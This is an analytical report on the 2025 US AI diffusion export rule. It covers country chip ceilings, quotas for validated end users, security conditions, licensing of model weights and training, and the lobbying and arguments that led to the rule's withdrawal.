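BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until it had licensed a country's full ceiling of 790 million TPP. After that it would apply a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. The ceiling covered all three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 could get no more chips by this route until at least 2028, unless BIS changed the rule. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the ceiling, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting.

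If a government assured the United States that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise that country's ceiling by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), and would add the country to a published list. No countries were on the list when the rule came out.

One company could in principle take a country's entire allocation, because the rule did not divide it among buyers. But BIS made it harder to reserve a share for a project that might never happen. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

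Because the ceiling was set in TPP, it would have covered fewer chips as chips improved. Harithas converts the allocation into about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s, the two generations after the H100. Having fewer chips would not by itself have meant less computing power. The ceiling would have fallen behind mainly because leading developers kept building larger clusters while it stayed fixed until the end of 2027.

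The GB300 also shows a flaw in TPP as a measure of training capacity. It is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 on the 16-bit numbers common in training, but it counts as nearly four H100s because TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest result, which for the GB300 is 4 bits. Developers use 4-bit numbers more for running models than for training them. A country that filled its allocation with GB300s would therefore have had roughly a third less 16-bit training speed than one that filled it with H100s.

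### Small orders

Buyers outside Tier 3 could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS called this the low processing performance exception. PYMNTS describes the typical buyers as universities and research organisations.

These orders did not count against the country's allocation, and the rule did not limit how many buyers in a country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have bought more chips in one year than the country's allocation allowed over three years. A company could not multiply its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries, because BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent.

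The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the chips had to come directly from an exporter, not through a distributor. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A buyer with 1,700 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

### Quotas for approved companies

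Large operators had two other ways to get chips. BIS split the validated end user programme of October 2024 into a national approval (NVEU) and a universal one (UVEU). Chips shipped under either approval did not count against the country's allocation.

BIS illustrates the difference in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* with a hypothetical company, ABC. Before ABC is approved, every chip it buys under a licence counts against the host country's 790 million TPP. Once it becomes an NVEU, it needs no further licences and has its own quota.

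Any company headquartered outside Tier 3 could apply to become an NVEU. It needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate, and each approval came with a quota that grew over time:

| Period | TPP per company and country | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
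| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These are totals for the chips in place, so a company with 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 could add 20,000 in the second. Every figure is a multiple of 15,825, almost exactly the TPP of one H100, so BIS probably chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP.

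BIS said the quotas represented clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those it expected the most advanced models to need. As a rough check, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in September 2024, and the NVEU quota reached that size in the last quarter of 2025.

Several NVEUs could operate in the same country, each with a full quota. Five of them in Malaysia could together have held 1.6 million H100 equivalents in 2027, 32 times the country's allocation. The 790 million TPP allocation limited only the chips going to companies that had not accepted BIS's security conditions, and small orders were exempt. BIS said it hoped the allocations would encourage such companies to seek approval.

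### A company with a million chips

Only companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries could become Universal Validated End Users (UVEUs). A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit on total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited how they distributed their computing power across countries, counting all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

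A UVEU could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A UVEU from the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. For a US company with a million H100 equivalents, the limits would work out as follows:

| Location | Rule | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
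| All foreign countries together | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
| All countries outside Tier 1 | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The 250,000 chips allowed outside Tier 1 would have counted toward the 500,000 allowed abroad, so a company using its whole foreign share would have had to put at least 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan or Germany. It would have needed sites in at least four countries to place 250,000 chips in Tier 2. A Japanese company of the same size would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but could have kept all its other chips in any mix of Tier 1 countries.

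Because the limits were percentages, a company already at its 25% limit had to add three chips in Tier 1 for every one it added in Tier 2. A UVEU would have needed nearly 4.6 million H100 equivalents in total to hold 320,000 in one Tier 2 country, the amount an NVEU could hold there in 2027.

For a small company, the 7% limit could allow fewer chips than the small-order exception. A Dutch cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400 of them in Brazil as a universal validated end user (UVEU), while an unapproved buyer could have ordered 1,700 a year without a licence.

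### Security conditions

The owner of the chips had to apply for approval, even if another company owned the building. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own approval. Approved owners and operators both had to follow 19 guidelines.

Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for cloud services, and pass an outside audit every year. Rooms holding the core servers could not have windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, and they had to do extra checks on people who had worked for companies headquartered in one.

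The guidelines also barred approved companies from having links to the military or intelligence bodies that BIS already restricted, and required them to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies. The second condition would have been expensive for many operators in Asia and the Gulf that had bought Chinese network equipment because it was cheap.

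To detect diversion, BIS required a count of the chips at each facility twice a year and a security plan for every shipment. NVEUs also had to explain how they could show the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chips are less than 150 kilometres from the server.

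An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and, with it, the ability to buy chips without individual licences. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the strictest requirements on data-centre, network and personnel security.

### Could a country reach 10²⁶ operations within its allocation?

BIS said Tier 2 countries would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier" within their allocations. Elsewhere, the rule set 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for controls on the most advanced models. The conversion from TPP to training operations shows that a country could have reached this threshold within its ceiling.

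Suppose one company took the whole allocation and put the chips in a single cluster. At the 40% utilisation assumed throughout:

**Peak speed = 790,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second**

**Speed in practice = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 = 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second**

**Time for 10²⁶ operations = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.0 × 10¹⁹) = about 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days**

The run would take 78 days at 30% utilisation and 47 days at 50%. With double the allocation and 40% utilisation, the company could finish in about a month.

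Harithas estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 70 megawatts. A Gulf investment fund could have afforded the chips. It would have been harder to persuade other local buyers, or the government, to let one company have the country's entire allocation for three years. The country would also have had little chance of keeping up with developers who used well over 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

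Approved companies could have reached this size more easily. The hypothetical US company could place 70,000 H100 equivalents in one Tier 2 country, enough to perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An NVEU using its full 2027 quota could perform nearly 10²⁷ in the same period. The hardware quotas thus left room for very large training runs in Tier 2, and BIS relied on separate conditions on training and model weights to prevent them.

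### BIS's reasons

BIS first argued that sending advanced chips or models abroad increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when they go to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. With a worldwide license requirement, BIS could examine any suspicious sale and learn where the chips were and who was using them.

But BIS also accepted that the United States had reasons to export large numbers of chips. It expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and thought US developers might need large clusters abroad to remain ahead. It used the licence exceptions and company approvals to try to allow these exports while keeping the largest clusters in places with a low risk of diversion.

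In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

The risk of diversion is a good argument for the security conditions and for a low ceiling on unapproved buyers. It is a much weaker argument for requiring US companies to keep half their computing power at home, since BIS regarded Germany and Japan as safe enough to receive unlimited chips. That requirement makes more sense as a way to keep the industry in the United States. BIS explained how it arrived at the NVEU quotas but gave no similar explanation for the 50%, 25% and 7% limits.

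BIS also expected a staged release to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread worldwide. Of the agency's reasons, this came closest to a concern about training itself. But the delay would have applied only outside Tier 1, so it would not have slowed the first developer to train a dangerous model in Texas or France.

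BIS said the rule would not affect most of the AI trade and estimated that it would add only 800 submissions to its workload. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, disputed that the scope was narrow, arguing that the quotas covered a wide range of mainstream computing products (SIA, 2025).

### Why the quotas favoured US cloud companies and US sites

The largest American cloud companies had the most to gain from universal approval, because a percentage limit lets a company that owns more chips place more of them abroad. They could also use one approval in many countries. BIS planned to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and promised not to add requirements beyond the published guidelines.

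NVEU applicants had no such promise. BIS could impose further conditions depending on the country, and it could ask for a list of current and potential customers, which UVEUs did not have to provide. The rule was also inconsistent about the applicant's host government. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before granting approval, but another made an agreement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Under the second provision, a company in Jakarta could have met every security standard and still been ineligible until Indonesia and the United States reached an agreement.

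American providers also had less to change. Many already ran services for the US government under FedRAMP, and Harithas expected the compliance work to be routine for them. A Tier 2 operator might have had to replace its Chinese network equipment to qualify.

Harithas argues that the extra time would have mattered because companies usually borrow to build data centres and must start repaying the loans even if the racks aren't full. An operator waiting for approval would have had a strong reason to lease its building to an American company that could install chips immediately. The data centre would still have been in Malaysia or Brazil, but a US company would have owned the chips and chosen the customers.

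Malaysia's plans suggest how strong this pressure could have been. Harithas, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the country was projected to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it designed for the newest Nvidia chips. That half could hold around 1.2 million H100s. Malaysia's allocation would have filled about 70 megawatts, or 4%, of that half, leaving the rest to approved companies and small orders. These were projections, and developers do not always finish the data centres they announce.

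The case that the quotas would have moved clusters to the United States is weaker. In the same data, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three quarters. For the industry overall, the quotas would mostly have preserved this distribution and limited how far it could shift as companies looked for cheap power abroad. Harithas expected some projects to move from Southeast Asia to other Tier 1 countries, especially Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts planned.

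Some Tier 2 countries would have gained from the diffusion rule. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, who already needed licences, could have made small orders without one, and a company such as G42 could have applied for a quota with published limits through 2027.

Some US companies would have had to change their plans. Oracle intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably take it over the 7% limit. Oracle could have built more in Tier 1 to enlarge the total on which the limit was based. The rule also appears to have let a US company apply for national approval in Malaysia instead, with a quota that did not depend on its size elsewhere. But Oracle would then have had to give BIS its customer list, and might have had to wait for an agreement between the US and Malaysian governments.

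## How the diffusion rule also regulated training itself

The chip quotas left room for very large training runs in Tier 2, so BIS also restricted some of the runs themselves, through promises that companies had to make to get chips, and controlled the movement of the finished model weights. Companies never had to comply with these provisions, and when BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". The only evidence about the provisions is their text and the agency's explanation of it.

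### Which weights needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ECCN 4E091 to its control list to cover the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters would have needed a licence or a licence exception to send such weights to any country. BIS would presumptively have denied the licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1.

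BIS chose to control weights because a model without them produces meaningless output. A rival can often copy or reconstruct the rest of the program, but it needs thousands of advanced chips to make its own weights. Someone who has the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily, and a thief can copy the files without limit. The rule required no new permission to use a model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send the model requests. A Brazilian company could therefore use an American model but would have had little chance of getting a licence to hold a copy.

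BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because companies around the world already had the weights of smaller models, and it expected the next generation to make weapons development and cyberattacks considerably easier. It acknowledged that the number of operations was only a proxy for what a model could do. The rule's technical notes give a worked example for a simple network, which leads to a common approximation:

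**Training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data points**

For each data point, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 34 trillion short pieces of text would therefore take just over 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, counted toward the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not.

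The notes also covered developers who trained a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that had generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on text from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would have been over the threshold. This closed a loophole, but it required developers to know a figure that the other company might keep secret.

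The control did not apply to published weights. It also exempted models built by further training published ones, if the extra training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a figure based on the best published model. BIS's explanation of the rule gave the operations figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

That figure could also raise the main threshold. It was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free. The figure was not meant to fall as methods improved.

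The exemption depended on the number of training operations, not on capability, although BIS described it as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one. If an efficient developer could match the best open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶. A badly trained closed model that had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would still have needed a licence, even if the best open model was better.

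### Weights as a product of American chips

A model trained in the United States was clearly under US jurisdiction. For models trained elsewhere, BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l). It applied to ECCN 4E091 model weights produced abroad by a "plant", or a major component of one, if the plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and belonged to one of the listed categories of advanced chips and computers. The data centre was the plant, and its chips were major components.

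Paragraph (l) relied on the existing rule for chips, which brought processors made in Taiwan under the EAR. If a data centre in Norway used those processors to train a model, the weights came under the EAR too. They would remain under it even after further training on hardware that the United States did not control. The rule did not cover a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

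A developer did not need a licence to produce weights that fell under US jurisdiction, but it needed a licence or a licence exception to export, reexport or transfer them. The exception that allowed chip sales within Tier 1 also covered weights. It let companies headquartered in Tier 1 keep weights in their own facilities anywhere outside Tier 3 if the facilities met BIS's security standards for data centres, networks and personnel.

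### The conditions on training and renting

How an operator had obtained its chips determined whether it could train a 4E091 model or rent the chips out for someone else to do so. BIS could authorise either activity where it was otherwise barred.

| Source of the chips | Training its own 4E091 model | Renting out chips for such training |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 licence exception | Allowed | Barred for customers headquartered or located outside Tier 1 |
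| UVEU or NVEU approval | Barred outside Tier 1 | Barred for customers headquartered outside Tier 1 |
| Licence under a country allocation | No general condition | No general condition |
| Small-order exception | No condition | No condition |
| Purchase inside the United States | No condition | No condition |

The conditions for validated end users were the strictest. BIS barred them from training a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside Tier 1, so a company could not run most of the work in Texas and the rest in Brazil. The condition also applied to the company's parents and subsidiaries, and the ban on renting covered more than the data centres that received chips under the approval. Read literally, the ban would have required an American cloud company that wanted universal approval to build in Brazil to stop renting clusters in Virginia to Indian developers for training such models.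 This would have given BIS some control over training inside the United States, but only where a company had accepted the condition to expand abroad.

Validated end users could still fine-tune a 4E091 model in Tier 2 if they used no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵, or about 73 days of computing on 10,000 H100s. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 10²⁶, enough training to bring a new model under the control. The rule did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning shared one allowance.

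The rule also did not clearly separate running a model from training it. Validated end users could rent out chips for running models, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. But some training methods have a model generate large numbers of answers and then adjust its weights according to how good the answers are. A company might have tried to generate the answers in Abu Dhabi and make the adjustments in Texas. The rule's formula could count the operations used to generate data toward the 10²⁶ threshold, but the rule did not specify whether generating the data abroad was training "in part".

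Red flag 28, a new warning sign in BIS's compliance guidance, applied to cloud providers however they had obtained their chips. Before helping to train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside Tier 1, a provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. BIS was particularly concerned about foreign companies' American subsidiaries, which could train a model on a US cloud and then send it to the parent. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding an illegal export, but it could go ahead with the training if the weights would stay in the United States.

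Validated end users could store 4E091 weights only in Tier 1, or in a facility elsewhere outside Tier 3 that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. The second kind of facility had to meet the security standards. Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to extract the full weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which a busy chatbot would easily exceed.

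### Four training runs

Suppose a French developer trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Norway. It could buy the chips under the Tier 1 exception or rent them from a Norwegian company, and either way it would not need American permission for the run. The weights would fall under US jurisdiction through paragraph (l). Sending them to Paris would be a reexport, but the developer could use the same exception. Selling a copy to an Emirati company would require a licence that BIS would presumptively deny.

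The security the developer would have needed in Paris is less clear. The regulation appears to require any facility that receives weights under the exception to meet the American security standards, even in Tier 1. BIS's summary of the exception mentions no such condition for transfers to Tier 1 countries, but elsewhere in its explanation BIS said exporters could not use the exception unless the recipient had the security measures. On the stricter reading, a French company would have needed a data centre that met a US government standard to bring home a model it had trained in Norway.

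The diffusion rule would have directly barred a US developer with universal validated end user status from training the same model from scratch in the United Arab Emirates without BIS's authorisation. The guidelines gave no standard for deciding such requests. If BIS agreed, the developer could have sent the finished weights to the United States without an export licence, because sending them there from the Emirates is neither an export nor a reexport under the EAR. Without authorisation, it could still have fine-tuned the model in the Emirates within the 25% limit, stored the weights in a secure facility there and served customers.

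The developer might instead have rented a cluster from an Emirati company with national approval. The ban on renting covered only customers headquartered outside Tier 1, so it did not apply to an American customer. But the condition also barred the approved company from "training" such a model outside Tier 1, without specifying whether the owner of the chips trains a model when a customer runs the software. BIS wanted to keep these runs in Tier 1, which favours the stricter reading that the owner does.

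Companies could also use a third route, individual chip licences. BIS would presume approval for recipients headquartered in Tier 1 countries, but under another provision it would count chips sent to the Emirates toward that country's ceiling. Both policies applied to an American company in Abu Dhabi, and the regulation did not specify which prevailed. Neither policy banned training, though BIS could have added a ban as a licence condition.

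An Indian developer renting chips from a Japanese cloud company would probably have been unable to do the training run. If the Japanese company had received its chips under the Tier 1 exception, it had certified that it would not rent them out for this purpose. If it was a universal validated end user, a similar ban would have applied. Even if the run had gone ahead, sending the weights from Japan to India would have required a licence that BIS would presumptively have denied.

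The certificate covered only chips that the Japanese company had received under the exception. If the company was not a validated end user and had bought enough chips before the rule, it could have rented those out subject only to the red flag. The developer could then have left the weights in Japan and served Indian users through an API. The certificate also lacked the words "in whole or in part", so it was unclear whether it covered a provider that hosted only half of a training run.

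No provision directly prevented an Indian developer from training a 4E091 model on chips licensed under India's allocation. With the whole allocation of 50,000 H100s, the developer could have reached 10²⁶ operations in 59 days. It was not a validated end user, so the training ban would not have applied to it, and it would not have signed a Tier 1 certificate. Paragraph (l) would have covered the weights, but if they stayed on the developer's own machines, there would have been no export or reexport to license.

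The rules on transfers within a country might still have limited what the developer did next. Giving the weights to another Indian company would have changed the end user and so required a licence. Moving the model from research to commercial use might have counted as a change of end use, but the rule did not address this. BIS could also have made the chip licences conditional on limits to training. Without such a condition, an Indian company that had passed BIS's security review and become an NVEU would have needed permission for a training run that an unapproved competitor could start without it, though the country ceiling would have been the competitor's main obstacle.

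### Legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and training a model is none of these. One could object that BIS was using its power over goods to regulate an activity, often in another country, that Congress had not put under its control.

The case for BIS's legal authority is strongest for the conditions on chips. A company that did not want to make promises about training could decline the approval or exception and apply for an ordinary licence. BIS had long attached conditions to licences, and the Act also allows other actions necessary to carry it out. The conditions bound the company that received the hardware, so BIS did not need to abandon its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export.

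Paragraph (l) is harder to defend on this basis, because it would have applied to a French developer that had made no commitments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS argued that weights produced abroad with American technology were as dangerous as weights produced at home. That is a good reason to want jurisdiction, but it does not settle whether a model is the product of a data centre in the way that a chip is the product of a factory. BIS never enforced the rule, so companies had little reason to take the question to court.

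The US government later applied export controls to individual models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department was about to lift controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and that users would probably regain access. Those controls applied to finished models, so they did not test BIS's power over training.

### Detecting a training run

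An inspector could count a model's weights but could not work out how many operations went into training it without also knowing how much data the developer had used. A developer could also divide a training run between two cloud companies so that each saw only 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The rule required validated end users to report their chips to BIS, log how customers used their systems, and keep records for five years. BIS would also have received large buyers' certificates under the Tier 1 exception, but the exception did not require those buyers to report later on what their customers trained.

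In the agency's view, developers of advanced models decide how many operations a training run will use before they start it, so a cloud company could have asked customers to state that number in the contract. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips for months, so an honest provider would have known whom to ask. The conditions would probably have deterred large cloud companies that depended on getting more American chips. They would have done much less to stop a provider willing to accept a false answer, or a customer that divided its work carefully.

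### The exemption for published weights

A developer could have published its model weights online without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single hospital in Switzerland. Anyone could then have downloaded them, including the Chinese military. The guidelines for validated end users also said that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights. This left open whether a company could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in the Emirates if it promised to publish the weights. The ban would seem to apply because the weights would be unpublished during training, but enforcing it would prevent publication, which BIS said it did not want to obstruct.

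The exemption for open models followed the existing principle that published information is outside the EAR. BIS also knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Small companies used open models for products such as translation software, and independent researchers used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching for new risks.

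That judgement depended on developers keeping their best models closed, which they had a commercial reason to do, since a company that gives its weights away can no longer charge for exclusive access to them. But the law firm King & Spalding, in summarising the rule, cited a November 2024 report that the gap between open and closed models might be shrinking. A Chinese company could also have published a model powerful enough to raise the threshold, which would have let American developers export closed models that BIS had previously considered too dangerous to send abroad without a licence.

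## Why the diffusion rule was withdrawn in May 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the diffusion rule before BIS published it. In the four months after publication, they made their case to the Trump administration, while foreign governments and Republican members of Congress made many of the same complaints. The AI developer Anthropic and two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wanted to keep the rule's basic structure and revise the details. BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

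### Lost sales

Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than from those sold in the United States, according to Fortune, and 17% of its revenue came from China. These figures don't measure how much the rule would have cost Nvidia, because older controls already covered the Chinese sales and companies based in Tier 1 could still buy unlimited chips there. Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle objected in the company's statement on the rule that BIS would be controlling technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, but the published rule let sellers ship gaming cards to Tier 2 without a licence.

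Oracle's executive vice president, working from a draft of the rule, made the much larger claim that it would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80% (Glueck, 2025, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*). He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis data, in which Tier 1 had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

In *America Last* (2025), Glueck criticized how the final rule set allowances for universal validated end users. A company's allowance abroad was a percentage of all its advanced chips, so it could gain the right to install more in Brazil by installing more in Texas for an unrelated purpose. Glueck argued that whether a given number of chips in a country was a security problem didn't depend on how many the company owned elsewhere. He also calculated that a company placing the full 7% in each Tier 2 country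 would reach the 25% limit for all such countries after about three and a half of them. He concluded that most countries would get nothing from these companies, but a company could instead have placed 1% in each of 25 countries.

The chip shortage also weakened the argument about lost sales. If Nvidia could sell every chip it made, a cap on exports to India would mostly have changed who bought them. Cloud companies could not switch customers so easily, because some countries require data to stay within their borders and users want the faster responses that a nearby data centre provides.

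Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global*, published in February 2025, said that customers in Tier 2 already worried about whether the company could supply them in future. It said BIS had wrongly put countries including Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia in that tier. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so it would probably have met the 50% minimum anyway. The company wanted BIS to remove the numerical limits but keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers used AI.

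### Would buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

Almost every opponent warned that Tier 2 countries would buy from China instead. Microsoft compared the risk to China's rise in 5G mobile networks, as did two Republican House members in a letter (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). Seven Republican senators predicted that buyers would choose cheap Chinese substitutes (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Beijing was already telling other countries they could not rely on the United States (Semafor, *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs*, 2025).

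Both sides cited DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence. Glueck took it as a sign that developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them and better methods. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had relied on American chips and that its founder had called the US embargo the company's main constraint.

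Anthropic also had evidence about the Chinese chips. Huawei's newest AI processor, the Ascend 910C, did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about 20% of the 910Bs produced were free of defects. Chinese companies had recently ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's weakened H20s, for $16 billion. If they needed that many American chips at home, Huawei probably didn't have enough to spare for large data centres in Malaysia or Brazil.

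A large shift to Chinese hardware before the quotas ran out in 2027 therefore looked unlikely. The critics' argument was stronger for later years, because unmet demand in Tier 2 would have given Chinese manufacturers customers and a reason to expand. Chinese AI models could also spread without Chinese chips. Harithas argued that the exemption for published weights would encourage Tier 2 countries to build on open models, where Chinese developers were especially active.

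### Allies in the second tier

The best evidence for the rule's opponents was the reaction of allied governments. On the day the US announced the rule, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

BIS had left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of Tier 1. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) describes members' concern that this would divide the single market, in which companies are supposed to operate on equal terms across the EU. The concern was well founded, because a Polish company would have needed a licence to equip a data centre in Germany when a German competitor might not. Turkel quotes a similar objection from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. Others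 feared for plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), from the news service Science Business.

There was less evidence that the ceilings would soon have held these countries back. The researchers Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy noted in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that most data centres had far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, though they thought India would reach its ceiling quickly. They still agreed that the tiers had caused needless offence, including in India and Israel, and proposed moving the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into the favoured group. According to Glueck, Switzerland and Poland had been in that group in a draft leaked about two weeks before publication.

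### Paperwork and consultation

Nvidia and Oracle complained that BIS had written the rule without consulting the industry. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency set binding requirements before taking comments. The comment period closed on May 15, the day most of the requirements were due to start, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

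Harithas thought large American cloud companies could easily meet the security conditions, but Glueck disagreed. He pointed out that FedRAMP High, the standard the companies had to meet, requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction. If BIS had applied this requirement literally, no site in Norway or Japan could have qualified.

Withdrawing the rule would not necessarily reduce officials' work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that negotiating separately with dozens of countries would require thousands of licensing decisions, in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments could each object or add conditions. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42. The rule's fixed ceilings and published exceptions were complicated to read, but they settled many questions in advance that officials would otherwise have to answer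 case by case.

### The case for keeping the largest clusters in trusted countries

Supporters of the rule thought the location of large clusters would matter more as AI became more powerful. Anthropic expected systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027. It feared that cheap energy and subsidies would draw data centres abroad, as had happened with solar panels and batteries, and that the United States might depend on foreign computing power within three to five years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were particularly worried about the Gulf states, which could offer generous subsidies but did not share all US interests.

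These were forecasts, and the comparison with solar panels shows only that an industry can move. Anthropic had better data on the older controls, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese developers had increased theirs only threefold. This was some evidence that restricting China's access to chips worked, but it was not evidence that the United States also needed to limit Microsoft's data centres in Poland.

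Smuggling was the most immediate security argument, though Anthropic's examples varied in quality. In one, a woman hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but they were Intel desktop processors, according to the article Anthropic cited. Another involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. In a far more relevant case, Anthropic said prosecutors in Singapore had alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia servers. That sum would buy up to about 16,000 H100s at the price Anthropic gave.

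The Carnegie researchers added that smugglers could move to other countries. BIS had extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. The researchers expected controls there to push smuggling towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. This was a good reason for a worldwide licence requirement but not for the 7% limit, which they thought would have done little for security given the rule's other conditions.

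The two sides disagreed less about frontier training than their language suggested. Glueck accepted that the United States must control the development abroad of frontier models that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He argued that clusters able to train such models used too much power to hide, so BIS should find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and leave ordinary cloud services alone. Anthropic wanted to let Tier 2 countries get more chips if they agreed to prevent smuggling and remote access from China.

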